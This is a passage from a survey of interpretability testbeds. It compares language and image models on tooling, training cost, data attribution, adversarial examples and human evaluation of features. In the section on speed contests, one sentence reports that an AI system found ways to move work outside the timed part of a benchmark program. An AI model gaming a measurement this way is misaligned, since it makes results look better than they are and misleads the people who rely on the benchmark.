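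Olmicro cannot fully replace Pythia because its larger models are pre-trained on more text, from 423 billion tokens for the smallest to 5.07 trillion for the largest. A difference between those two models could therefore come from model size or from the amount of text. Researchers can compare checkpoints at equal numbers of tokens, but the checkpoints may be at different stages of their training schedules.

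Olmicro also has a different architecture, in which four fifths of the layers are recurrent, carrying a running summary forward, and the rest use full attention. This probably makes the suite a better guide to models with similar hybrid designs, but Pythia is still simpler for studying how attention heads work together.

### Released sparse autoencoders

Researchers who use an openly released model may still have to train sparse autoencoders for it. In 2024, Google DeepMind removed much of this work for its Gemma models by releasing Gemma Scope, a collection of trained autoencoders. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) extends the collection to all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both the base and chat versions.

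Every layer has at least twelve autoencoders, covering the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. There are also eight transcoders. The dictionaries have about 16,000 or 262,000 entries, with larger ones for selected layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the release, reports that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters.

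Bricken and colleagues had penalized the total activation of the dictionary entries, but this training method counts the active ones. Up to constant factors, it minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ(n − n*)²,

where the first term is the reconstruction error, as before, n is the number of active entries and n* is a target. Each entry also has its own threshold and is inactive below it. Researchers can therefore choose how many entries will typically be active. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests dictionaries of 262,000 entries with 30 to 60 active for most work on behaviour, and transcoders for tracing circuits.

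The instructions for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* show how to load an autoencoder with a few lines of Python, and Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) lets people explore features in a web browser. Researchers had already used the earlier release to study hallucination and to find information that a model has learned but that doesn't appear in its answers.

Google has not released Gemma 3's training data or intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can use the autoencoders to study the model's features in detail but can't trace how those features developed, which is possible with Pythia. It is also unclear how far to trust the features. McDougall and colleagues note that there is no agreed, reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality, and their team has given lower priority to basic research on the method. Researchers who download the autoencoders don't have to train their own, but they still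 need to check the features they find.

Some researchers now question whether autoencoders are needed. Nick Cammarata, who led the work on curve detectors, has changed his mind about InceptionV1's later layers. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he attributes their confusing neurons to design problems and weak tools rather than superposition. He reports that in a better architecture of the same size, trained on the same data, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons in language models can also be described briefly and their behaviour predicted, and they have published an atlas of these neurons.

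If Cammarata's account holds up, researchers could start studying almost any downloaded model without an autoencoder, and Gemma Scope would save them less work. But he calls the account a working hypothesis, and it conflicts with earlier evidence, such as the blind test in which Adam Jermyn could not interpret the median neuron in a one-layer model.

### Prisma

Prisma is the closest counterpart to these tools for image models. Joseph and colleagues attributed vision's slower progress partly to missing software and weights, and built a single interface for more than 75 vision and video transformers. It uses the same naming conventions as TransformerLens, the standard library for language models, so someone who has worked on GPT-2 can switch to vision models fairly easily. The models mostly came from existing public libraries. Researchers had mainly lacked a convenient way to inspect their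 internals, along with ready-made autoencoders.

The project released more than 80 sets of autoencoder weights, which cover every layer of base-sized versions of CLIP and of DINO, an image model trained without labels. It also released nine tiny vision transformers with one to four layers, all trained on ImageNet and some attention-only. Researchers can use these for small-scale tests like those Elhage and colleagues ran on tiny language models.

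The autoencoders are harder to use than their language counterparts because nobody knows how sparse they should be. Autoencoders for GPT-2 Small typically have 12 to 74 active entries per token. Joseph and colleagues needed about 500 or more per image patch to reconstruct CLIP's activations comparably well. When they allowed only 64 or 128, many features still had several unrelated meanings.

Part of the difference may come from how much each patch contains. CLIP divides an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens at once. Adjusting for this reduces the 500 active features to about 25, which is within the usual range for language. But 500 is still a lot for a person to examine, and Joseph and colleagues leave open what level of sparsity is right.

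Prisma also doesn't cover the image models that most researchers have used as testbeds. It supports transformers, whereas InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. CLIP and DINO are not classifiers with a fixed list of classes. A researcher who wants autoencoders for an ordinary image classifier will probably have to train them, as Gorton did for InceptionV1.

### Collections of small image classifiers

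Image classifiers clearly lead in the number of training runs available. *Model Zoos* (Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues, 2022) released 50,360 networks trained on eight image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Most have about 2,500 to 11,000 parameters, though some are standard ResNet-18 networks with about 11 million. Including checkpoints and pruned versions, the collection contains more than 3.8 million saved states.

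The team divided the networks into 27 groups, called zoos, each with one dataset and one architecture. Some zoos contain 1,000 runs that differ only in the seed. In others, the team varied settings such as the learning rate, the activation function and the method of choosing initial weights, with ten runs for each combination. Half of these zoos use the same ten seeds for every combination, so that researchers can separate the effect of a setting from the effect of the seed.

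No released set of language models is as large as this collection. The table compares the collection with three such sets. MultiBERTs consists of repeated training runs of BERT, and the GPT-2 runs come from Stanford.

| Collection | Training runs | Most runs differing only in seed | Checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Zoos | 50,360 | 1,000 | 51 for most |
| PolyPythias, with the original runs | 50 | 10 | 154 |
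| MultiBERTs | 25 | 25 | 28 for five runs, otherwise only the last |
| Stanford GPT-2 | 10 | 5 | 600 |

The number of runs matters most for rare outcomes. If 1% of runs fail in a particular way, the probability of seeing at least one such failure in n runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten runs and more than 99.99% for a thousand. A thousand runs would also give about ten examples to compare, whereas van der Wal and colleagues had two unusual runs to study.

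The networks in these model zoos are very simple. The small ones trained on MNIST with different seeds average 91% accuracy. Those trained on CIFAR-10 average 49%, though the ResNets do much better, at 92%. Findings from the zoos about random variation may not apply to language models, so PolyPythias is still better for checking a specific claim about language models.

### Tooling and setup

Language models are now easier to start with than vision models for studying features or circuits in a capable model. A researcher can load Gemma 3 and a matching autoencoder within minutes and choose among ten models. Prisma makes CLIP and DINO almost as easy to load, but offers fewer ready-made autoencoders and less guidance on how to use them. Prisma is the natural choice when the question is about vision.

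Studying how abilities develop during training also takes less work with language models, because Pythia and Olmicro provide checkpoints, data and several model sizes in one place. Collections of trained image classifiers have checkpoints and public data too, but most of their networks can do little beyond classifying small images.

Image classifiers are easier to start on when a study needs hundreds or thousands of comparable networks, such as one that predicts a network's accuracy from its weights or measures how much the seed matters compared with the learning rate. Researchers can download zoos of trained classifiers and begin straight away. With language models, they would first have to choose the settings, write code to manage the runs and find somewhere to store the results.

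## What the testbeds cost

Researchers who want to change how training works, or repeat it thousands of times, have to pay for each training run. Two public speed contests, one for an image classifier and one for a small language model, show how little a run can cost after many people have worked to speed it up.

### Two speed contests

The image contest uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs. The aim is to reach an average of 94% accuracy on the test photographs as quickly as possible on one A100. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) started from a convolutional network that took 18.3 seconds. Fixing most of the first layer's weights in advance, using the statistics of small patches of the training images, cut the time to 8 seconds, the largest reduction. Several smaller changes brought it down to 3.29 seconds. One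 was to mirror each picture on alternate passes, rather than at random as is usual, so that the network saw fewer repeats.

The record has fallen several times since. Jordan's *cifar10 airbench* lists a later version that takes 2.59 seconds. An AI system from Hiverge then reached 1.98 seconds, and in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 1.83 by training on shrunken images for the first few passes. Fable also found ways to move work outside the timed part of the program, but the 1.83-second figure excludes those.

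The language contest, known as the NanoGPT speedrun, uses eight H100s, which are newer and faster processors than the A100. Entrants train a model, originally the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small, until its loss on a collection of web text falls to 3.28. This took 45 minutes when the contest began in 2024. By early 2026, the record was 95.2 seconds, according to *Aster* (2026), which describes an AI system for scientific research. In May, djdumpling and two classmates at Yale cut it to 81.2 seconds with a small change to the attention layers. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported a time of 77.5 seconds in June, again achieved by an automated system.

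To compare the contests, multiply each time by the number of processors:

May 2026: 81.2 × 8 ≈ 650 GPU-seconds, and 650 / 1.83 ≈ 355

June 2026: 77.5 × 8 = 620 GPU-seconds, and 620 / 1.83 ≈ 339

The language model therefore takes about 340 times as much processor time as the image classifier. On equal hardware the ratio would be larger, roughly 700 to 1,000 if an H100 does two to three times as much work per second as an A100.

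The ratio has fallen by a factor of nearly 20 in two years. In 2024 the language model took 45 minutes on eight GPUs, or 21,600 GPU-seconds, about 6,600 times Jordan's 3.29 GPU-seconds. The ratio fell probably partly because the language contest was new, while people had been competing to train quickly on CIFAR-10 since 2017 and had already found most of the easy speedups.

In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a larger language model in 3.04 hours on eight H100s for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026), which is 24.3 GPU-hours at $3 each. At this rate, one run of the language contest costs 52 cents and one run of the image contest costs 0.15 cents, both negligible for anyone who needs only a few runs. The image figure is probably a little high because that contest uses A100s, which usually rent for less than H100s.

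### How far to trust the ratio

The two targets may not be equally hard, and there is no common scale on which to compare them. On CIFAR-10, 94% is about the accuracy Karpathy reported for a human in 2011. A loss of 3.28 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4%, since e^−3.28 ≈ 0.04.

The ratio also depends heavily on the accuracy target for the image classifier. Jordan's fastest program for 96% accuracy takes 27.3 seconds on an A100, so raising the target from 94% to 96% reduces the ratio from about 340 to 23. An automated search described in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) later cut the time for 96% to about 25 seconds, which hardly changes the ratio.

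A more practical objection is that few researchers train networks this way. Jordan notes that most CIFAR-10 studies use a standard recipe, which takes seven minutes to train a ResNet-18 to 96% accuracy. That is 420 GPU-seconds, not far below the 620 for the language contest. Other image experiments took longer. In *Randomized Momentum Transport with Cheap Predictors* (2026), each CIFAR-10 run took 15 to 21 minutes on an A100, and in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), a typical run took 6 to 12 hours, even though it used only part of the data.

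*Which Geometry on Which Layer?* (2026) reports run times for both kinds of model. A language model with 31 million parameters took about an hour per run on an A100, while a vision transformer took between 2.8 and 6.4 hours, the reverse of the order in the contests. The study's largest language model, with a billion parameters, took about 140 hours. Researchers can therefore estimate little about compute time from the choice between images and text until they have also chosen a size, a target and a recipe.

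The contest code is public, so researchers can still use it. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) used the 94% recipe to test a method for updating weights, and each run took 3.68 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. The recipe suits experiments like this one, where the researcher changes one part of training and compares the results.

Jordan's program suits other questions less well. It runs the trained network on six shifted and mirrored versions of every test picture and averages the answers. Without this step, accuracy is 93.2%. The official time also leaves out compilation, which can take several minutes, so someone who wants a single network would do better with the slower version that skips compilation.

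A very short run can also make a good method look bad. In the language contest, djdumpling tried several optimizers that rely on slowly changing averages. All failed, probably because a run of about 1,500 steps ends before the averages become useful. The same methods might work in a full-length run, so a researcher who screened ideas only on contest code could wrongly discard them.

### Smaller language-native models

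The contest model isn't the smallest language model worth studying. The Sparse Transformer, the story model with understandable neurons, is much smaller, though its training was not tuned for speed. Korznikov and colleagues trained it on about 4.9 billion tokens. Its attention layers and blocks of neurons have about 22 million parameters between them, and the usual rule for the arithmetic in a training run is

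operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out how to change the weights takes about twice as much again. For the Sparse Transformer this gives

6 × 22 million × 4.9 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Jordan's 2.59-second program uses 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations, about 2,200 times fewer than the Sparse Transformer. It performs about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed, the Sparse Transformer would take 1.6 hours and cost about $5, and all 35 versions that Korznikov and colleagues trained would take about 34 hours and cost about $100.

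These estimates are low because research code seldom uses a processor as efficiently as contest code. The rule also leaves out the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary and can account for much of the computation in a small model. The true cost may be several times higher, but that would still be modest for a single project.

The smaller model costs more to train than the contest's larger one because it is trained far more thoroughly on its text than a contest entry would be, and nobody has spent two years speeding up its training. A contest for story models would probably lower the cost a lot.

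Algorithmic tasks take even less compute. The same rule gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations for training the modular addition network, which has about 225,000 parameters, for 10,000 passes over roughly 3,830 examples of three tokens each. That is roughly half as many operations as Jordan's image program uses. Training may take longer than this count suggests, since very small networks leave most of a processor idle, but researchers can make up for this by training many at once. Cloud's 256 digit classifiers, trained in parallel, averaged 0.06 seconds each.

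The table puts these figures side by side, with every GPU-hour priced at $3.

| Model and recipe | GPU time for one run | 10,000 runs | Cost of 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifiers, 256 at a time | 0.06 seconds | 10 minutes | $0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 to 94%, contest | 1.83 seconds | 5 hours | $15 |
| CIFAR-10 to 96%, contest | 27.3 seconds | 76 hours | $230 |
| CIFAR-10 to 96%, standard ResNet-18 | 7 minutes | 1,170 hours | $3,500 |
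| Language model, contest | 10.3 minutes | 1,720 hours | $5,200 |
| Language model with 31 million parameters, research code | 1 hour | 10,000 hours | $30,000 |
| Sparse Transformer, estimated | 1.6 hours | 16,000 hours | $48,000 |

With the May record instead of the June one, 10,000 runs of the language contest would take about 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with five for CIFAR-10. The difference is trivial for one run, but it determines whether a small research group can afford 10,000.

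### Data attribution by retraining

Data attribution is one of the few methods that need that many runs. It is the attempt to trace a model's output to the training examples responsible for it. Alignment researchers might use it to find out which documents caused an unwanted behaviour in a language model.

The most direct way to test whether a training example mattered is to retrain the model without it. But removing one picture out of 50,000 usually changes very little, and random variation between runs can easily hide the effect. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) instead trained each network on a random subset of the data and used statistics to separate the effects of individual examples.

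They began with one test picture and recorded how confidently each network classified it, measured as the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any wrong class. They then looked for a weight θᵢ for every training picture i, such that

predicted confidence after training on the subset S′ = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ,

where the sum covers only the pictures in S′. A positive θᵢ means that training on picture i helps the network get the test picture right. There are 50,000 unknown weights for each test picture, so the fit needs a great many networks, although it becomes easier with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. The same networks serve for every test picture.

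Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, and more than three million in total across four subset sizes. Each network trained on half the data took 17 seconds on an A100, so a machine with eight A100s could train 40,000 a day. The 300,000 networks took about 1,400 GPU-hours, which would cost $4,300 at the price used here.

The formula was simple, but its predictions for new random subsets had a correlation above 0.99 with the networks' average confidence. It also predicted the effect of deliberately removing pictures. For half the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training pictures, 0.4% of the total, made networks misclassify them. Changing the labels of 35 well-chosen pictures had the same effect. The weights also revealed test pictures that had near-copies in the training data.

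A linear formula could have failed, since neural networks are highly nonlinear and examples could easily have mattered only in combination. Showing that it worked would have been hard on a language model. At the current contest speed, 300,000 language-model runs would take about 52,000 GPU-hours and cost $155,000. In 2022, long before the contest, they would have cost far more.

### The linear datamodeling score

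Most attribution methods try to avoid this retraining by estimating each example's effect from one or a few trained models. These estimates then need to be checked. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed what has become a standard test, the linear datamodeling score.

Suppose an attribution method gives each training example i a score τᵢ for its effect on one particular output. To test the method, a researcher draws m random subsets of the training data, S₁ to Sₘ, all of the same size, and trains a new model on each. Let fⱼ be the output of the model trained on Sⱼ, and let gⱼ be the sum of the scores τᵢ of the examples in Sⱼ. Then

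linear datamodeling score = ρ(f₁, …, fₘ; g₁, …, gₘ),

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It compares only the order of the two lists and is 1 if they agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose three retrained models give outputs of 2.1, 0.4 and 1.3. A method that predicted 5, 1 and 3 would score 1, because it put the models in the right order. One that predicted 3, 1 and 5 would score 0.5. The final figure is an average over many test examples.

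The score has a clear meaning because it tests what an attribution method is for, which is predicting what would happen if the training data were different. Judging a method by looking at the examples it picks out is less reliable, because two pictures can look alike to a person without one having much influence on how a network classifies the other.

Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough to estimate the score. Fitting the weights takes far more, so the image classifier's advantage matters much less here. Five hundred runs take 15 minutes at the CIFAR-10 contest speed. For the contest language model, they take 86 GPU-hours and cost about $260, which most research groups could afford.

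Their own method, TRAK, approximates a network by a simpler model whose response to a change in the training data is easy to calculate. It did about as well as the weights of Ilyas and colleagues with between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computation. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on BERT, which they trained to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. BERT had already learned from a large body of text, and each new run only adapted it to this task. This takes much less computation than starting from random weights, but it shows only which of the task's examples mattered. To test claims about the original training text, a researcher has to repeat the original training.

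*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that TRAK still requires training several models, though far fewer than the approach of Ilyas and colleagues. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's approximations mathematically. Replacing the network with a simpler model causes substantial errors, but TRAK can still tell highly influential examples from unimportant ones. It later compresses the data to save memory, and too much compression can destroy even that ability. The proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, but most modern networks have more, so retraining is still the most direct way to find out whether TRAK works on a particular model.

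A researcher developing a method of this kind might reasonably test dozens of versions on CIFAR-10, then check the best few on a small language model. A method that works on images may still fail on text, because a document contains many tokens to predict rather than a single label, and information about one fact may be spread over thousands of documents.

### Processor time and researcher time

How much these costs matter depends on what else a project costs. Suppose a researcher's time costs $100 an hour. One run of the language contest then costs as much as 19 seconds of the researcher's time, and the 500 runs for a datamodeling score cost as much as less than three hours. Ten thousand runs cost as much as 52 hours of work, and 300,000 cost as much as about nine months. For CIFAR-10, even 300,000 runs at contest speed would cost less than five hours of the researcher's time.

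By this measure, the low cost of training image classifiers matters little in most interpretability research. When a team spends months on one family of neurons, as the Circuits team did, it makes almost no difference whether the network cost a fraction of a cent or five dollars to train.

Small effects, however, take many runs to detect. Jordan gives the example of a change that improves average accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.02 percentage points, when accuracy normally varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.14. Confirming the improvement requires about 133 runs, which take 11.1 hours with a standard five-minute training program but 7.3 minutes with his 3.29-second one. Getting the answer sooner may be worth more to the researcher than the money saved on processors.

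The number of runs needed depends on how noisy the results are, and language models don't always need so many. djdumpling shortened the language recipe by 30 steps and used ten runs to show that the model still reached the target loss. Ten runs take less than two GPU-hours.

Processor costs also matter more when AI agents do the research. Prime Intellect, a company that provides computing power for AI, had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun in 2026 and released logs of about 10,000 runs. These used about 14,000 hours on H200s, a newer version of the H100, and would cost about $42,000 at $3 per hour. The average of 1.4 hours per run is eight times what the June record would imply. The table may therefore understate the cost of a real project, which includes failed and unoptimised runs that the records leave out.

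Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment, in which 18 AI models made 153 attempts, each lasting up to eight days on eight H200s. A full eight-day attempt takes 1,536 GPU-hours, or about $4,600. No researcher has to wait for the results, so computing makes up a much larger share of the total cost. An agent could test far more ideas for the same money on CIFAR-10, provided that an image classifier could test them.

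## What image models still offer

*Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024) introduced the Prisma toolkit to alignment researchers. In the comments, one reader gave several reasons, each having little to do with the cost of training, for studying image models. The commenter expected some general insights about neural networks to be easier to find in images than in text, but was thinking mostly of models that generate or reconstruct images, and only some of the reasons apply to classifiers.

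### Small models and known outputs

The commenter first argued that Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, was tiny compared with language models but did many impressive things. A researcher would therefore have fewer parts to explain, and the step from a toy model to an impressive one would be smaller.

Many image generators are no longer small. SDXL-Turbo, the generator behind the drawing tool in Goodfire's *painting with concepts*, has 3.5 billion parameters, and Qwen-Image, which Willison covered on its release in August 2025, has 20 billion. The smallest Gemma 3 language model has 270 million. Classifiers can still be small. ResNet-18 can sort photographs into a thousand classes with about 11 million parameters. A story model of that size writes fluent English, but only about a small child's world, and there is no common scale for comparing the two abilities.

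The commenter was especially interested in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, only a small part of the system. *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) explains that developers usually build such a generator in two stages. They first train an autoencoder on images, then train a second network to generate new images in the autoencoder's compressed representation.

The correct output of an autoencoder is known, because it should return the image it received. The same is true of a network that stores a single three-dimensional scene in its weights, taking coordinates and returning what is at that point. A researcher who built the scene with modelling software can look up the correct answer for any input, however complicated the scene. With a language model, a researcher can tell that it makes sense for a component to make some word more likely, but not whether it does so by the right amount.

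Toy models of superposition and networks trained on arithmetic also have known correct outputs, but their data are artificial. The commenter argued that some image models combine a known output with realistic data, and that developers already build them this way for practical reasons. The commenter conceded that researchers can make text autoencoders too, but these are not the language models people most want to understand. TinySQL is probably the closest match in language, since each English request has a correct database query.

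Knowing the perfect output has limited value even for autoencoders. A network that compresses an image has to lose some detail, and the perfect output doesn't show which details it should have discarded. Researchers mostly don't know the perfect output for a classifier, because labels don't determine what every score should be.

Generators also bring their own difficulties. A diffusion model, the kind used in Stable Diffusion, produces an image by removing noise over many steps. Joseph expected diffusion models to require a larger conceptual leap than vision transformers, which is why Prisma began with vision transformers. Some existing methods still work on diffusion models. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in several of them, but had to consider how the features varied between steps as well as between layers.

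### Features without names

The commenter also suspected that language makes interpretability look easier than it is. Researchers often start with a familiar concept, such as the indirect object of a sentence, and look for the circuit that handles it. When they search for features without a concept in mind, they tend to count a feature as interpretable if it matches something they can already name. A language model may rely heavily on patterns that are useful for prediction but that people have no words for.

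Pictures contain much structure that people recognize but can't easily describe. Painters, photographers and lighting experts have words for some of it, but no shared vocabulary covers it all. A researcher who studies an image generator would therefore have to learn to work with features that have no names, and might then handle such features better in language models. Joseph notes a related problem in vision transformers. A patch of yellow on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", and vision transformers have no equivalent of a language model's vocabulary to settle which.

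This argument is weaker for classifiers, as the commenter acknowledged. People choose the classes in advance, so a classifier's features often correspond to familiar things such as floppy ears. Curve detectors are easy to name as well.

Language models also contain features that are hard to name, such as the base64 feature that at first puzzled Bricken and colleagues. They worked it out by investigating an unfamiliar pattern, a skill that researchers are supposed to develop by studying image models. Image models may offer more practice, but nobody has yet shown that this practice improves researchers' work on language models.

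Another reason some researchers prefer image generators is that photographs record the physical world more directly than text does. A statistical link between the words "human" and "dog" is a fact about writing, and relating it to actual humans and dogs takes further work. Others reply that any realistic data will do for the questions researchers can currently answer, such as when a network divides its work among separate parts.

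### Continuous inputs

Image classifiers, like all image models, have the advantage of continuous inputs. Feature visualization and most methods for attacking classifiers depend on this because they follow gradients to a new image in small steps.

Researchers who work on text have to search among whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about a million ways to replace one token in a 20-token prompt, and about 480 billion ways to replace two. Gradients can suggest which replacements to try. But they describe the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large one, so the researcher still has to run the model on the candidates.

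Language models first turn each token into a vector, and their computation after that is continuous. Researchers can adjust these vectors or any later activations as smoothly as they adjust pixels. This is enough for many methods, including sparse autoencoders and activation steering. But the adjusted vectors usually don't correspond to any actual text, so this isn't enough when the aim is to find a prompt that a user might type.

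An image classifier may be too easy a testbed for finding inputs that trigger a rare, unwanted behaviour. A method that follows gradients might work well on pixels but fail on prompts, because the hard part is searching over tokens. Images are more useful when a researcher wants to avoid that difficulty and study something else, such as what the network's weak points have in common.

Continuous inputs can also be a disadvantage. To find which components of a language model handle a name, a researcher can change only the name in a sentence and compare the activations. It is less obvious how to change only one fact about a photograph. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman attributes slow progress on models that combine images and text to a lack of effective ways to corrupt images, and presents a new method. Rendered scenes might help too, since a researcher can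 remove or recolour a single object and render the picture again.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly. With images, researchers can state exactly what "slightly" means. If δ is the list of changes to the pixels, they require its size |δ| to be at most some limit ε. A common choice of size is the largest change to any pixel. The attack then repeats the step

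x ← Π[x + α sign(∇L(x))],

where L is the classifier's loss on the correct label, α is the step size, and Π moves the image back within the limit if it has gone too far.

No measure of this kind works as well for text. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" changes one word but reverses the meaning, while a complete paraphrase can keep almost the same meaning.

Adversarial examples matter for interpretability because superposition may help to cause them. Suppose a feature overlaps with m others, each with a dot product of c. An attacker who spreads a change of total length ε evenly over those m features changes each by ε/√m. The combined effect on the target is

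m × c × ε/√m = cε√m.

With 100 features and an overlap of 0.1, the contributions add up to ε, as much as the attacker could achieve by changing the target feature directly. Each contribution is small, and ordinary inputs rarely activate so many overlapping features at once, so the network performs well when it is not under attack.

In their toy model, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial attacks rose with superposition. They hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks superposition could explain. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied the question using stronger attacks and a real image classifier.

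Their toy networks stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They measured superposition by dividing the sum of the squared weights by the number of dimensions, which roughly gives the number of features stored per dimension. They then trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity and attacked each with input changes 10% as large as a typical input. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where features formed opposed pairs.

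Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse direction with adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data so that the network learns to resist them. The training reduced the number of features per dimension. Some of the resulting networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

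For the real classifier, they used versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and used the reconstruction error as an indirect measure of superposition. For the same number of active features, the error was lower in the more robust versions. Repeated attacks on the classifier also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a weaker one-step attack barely changed that number.

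These results fit the hypothesis, but in ResNet-18 Gorton and Lewis could test only whether changing robustness changed superposition, not the reverse. They also couldn't rule out that adversarial training made the activations easier to reconstruct for some other reason.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure and got a more complicated result. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, but then calculated the share pᵢ of the total activation that belonged to each feature i. Their measure of superposition is

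ψ = F/N, where F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

and N is the number of neurons. F is an effective number of features. If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. On toy models, where the researchers could calculate reference values from the weights, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with those values.

Bereska and colleagues applied adversarial training to networks of many sizes on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. The effective number of features as much as doubled on tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, the number should have fallen every time. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. They concluded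 that networks with spare capacity become more robust by adding features, while those without it have to use fewer.

The two studies may not conflict. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a ResNet-18 trained on it may have little spare capacity, whereas the same network has plenty on CIFAR-10. The studies also use different measures, and a network could have more features and still be easier to reconstruct. But the results of Bereska and colleagues rule out the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition.

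More direct evidence comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They invented a task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. Their network compresses the input with a matrix W and scores each class c by its direction v_c in the compressed layer. The most efficient change for turning class j into class k is then proportional to

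Wᵀ(v_k − v_j).

Attacks found by following gradients closely matched this formula, with average cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the compressed layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network could store the classes without overlap, and all 1,000 attacks failed. The formula also explains why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Different networks arrange the classes more similarly when their inputs are correlated, and the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% with uncorrelated inputs to 98% when correlations spanned all the classes.

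Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in vision transformers, narrowing the last layer before the output to force the class directions to overlap. An attack that made one of these networks mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They predicted such side effects from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrowed layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. However, the two-dimensional network was only 59% accurate, compared with 89% for the ten-dimensional one. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that other causes can too.

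In this line of research, toy models gave the clearest results. Stevinson and colleagues could recalculate the correct class after each attack, whereas researchers using photographs have to assume that a small change doesn't alter it. Image classifiers are a useful next step because they learn from natural data, and the size of a change to their inputs is still well defined. Language models can't easily replace them here. Bereska and colleagues measured superposition in Pythia's 70-million-parameter model, but they did all their adversarial training on images.

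### Human judgement

People can often judge a picture faster than they can read a passage of text. Joseph took a vision transformer trained only to classify whole images, applied its final layer to each patch separately, and displayed the predicted classes as emoji. In a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet, the model classified the cat's patches as a cat and the toilet's patches as a toilet. Anyone can check such a map in a second or two and spot errors, such as a bagel predicted in the middle of a green apple.

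Quick judgements are useful only if they are reliable, and their reliability has proved difficult to measure. In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested 80 features in each of nine vision models. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature and images that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. Larger and more capable models were not reliably easier to understand.

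Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. They repeated it for two of the models, replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the activation range. These images should have told participants almost nothing, so participants should have been right half the time. Instead, participants were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because they could work out the answer from what the feature did not respond to.

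In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the vision transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues say that the new baselines reverse this order, because ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its baseline and the transformer more than 26 above its own. But a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement, and both models achieved about 57% of the improvement available to them. The safer conclusion is that the original test can't separate them.

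Colin and colleagues designed two new tests without this flaw. In one, people saw what activated a feature and then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected it to respond. Let p be the proportion of the image where the feature is no stronger than at the click, and let q be the same proportion for a point of average strength. The score is

p/(2q) if p is less than q, and otherwise ½ + (p − q)/(2(1 − q)).

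A click at a point of average strength scores 0.5, and a click at the strongest point scores 1. In the other test, people described the feature in their own words, and a language model measured how similar the descriptions were.

The study compared two vision transformers trained on labelled images with four foundation models (general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks). The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives the median scores, with the clicking scores multiplied by 100.

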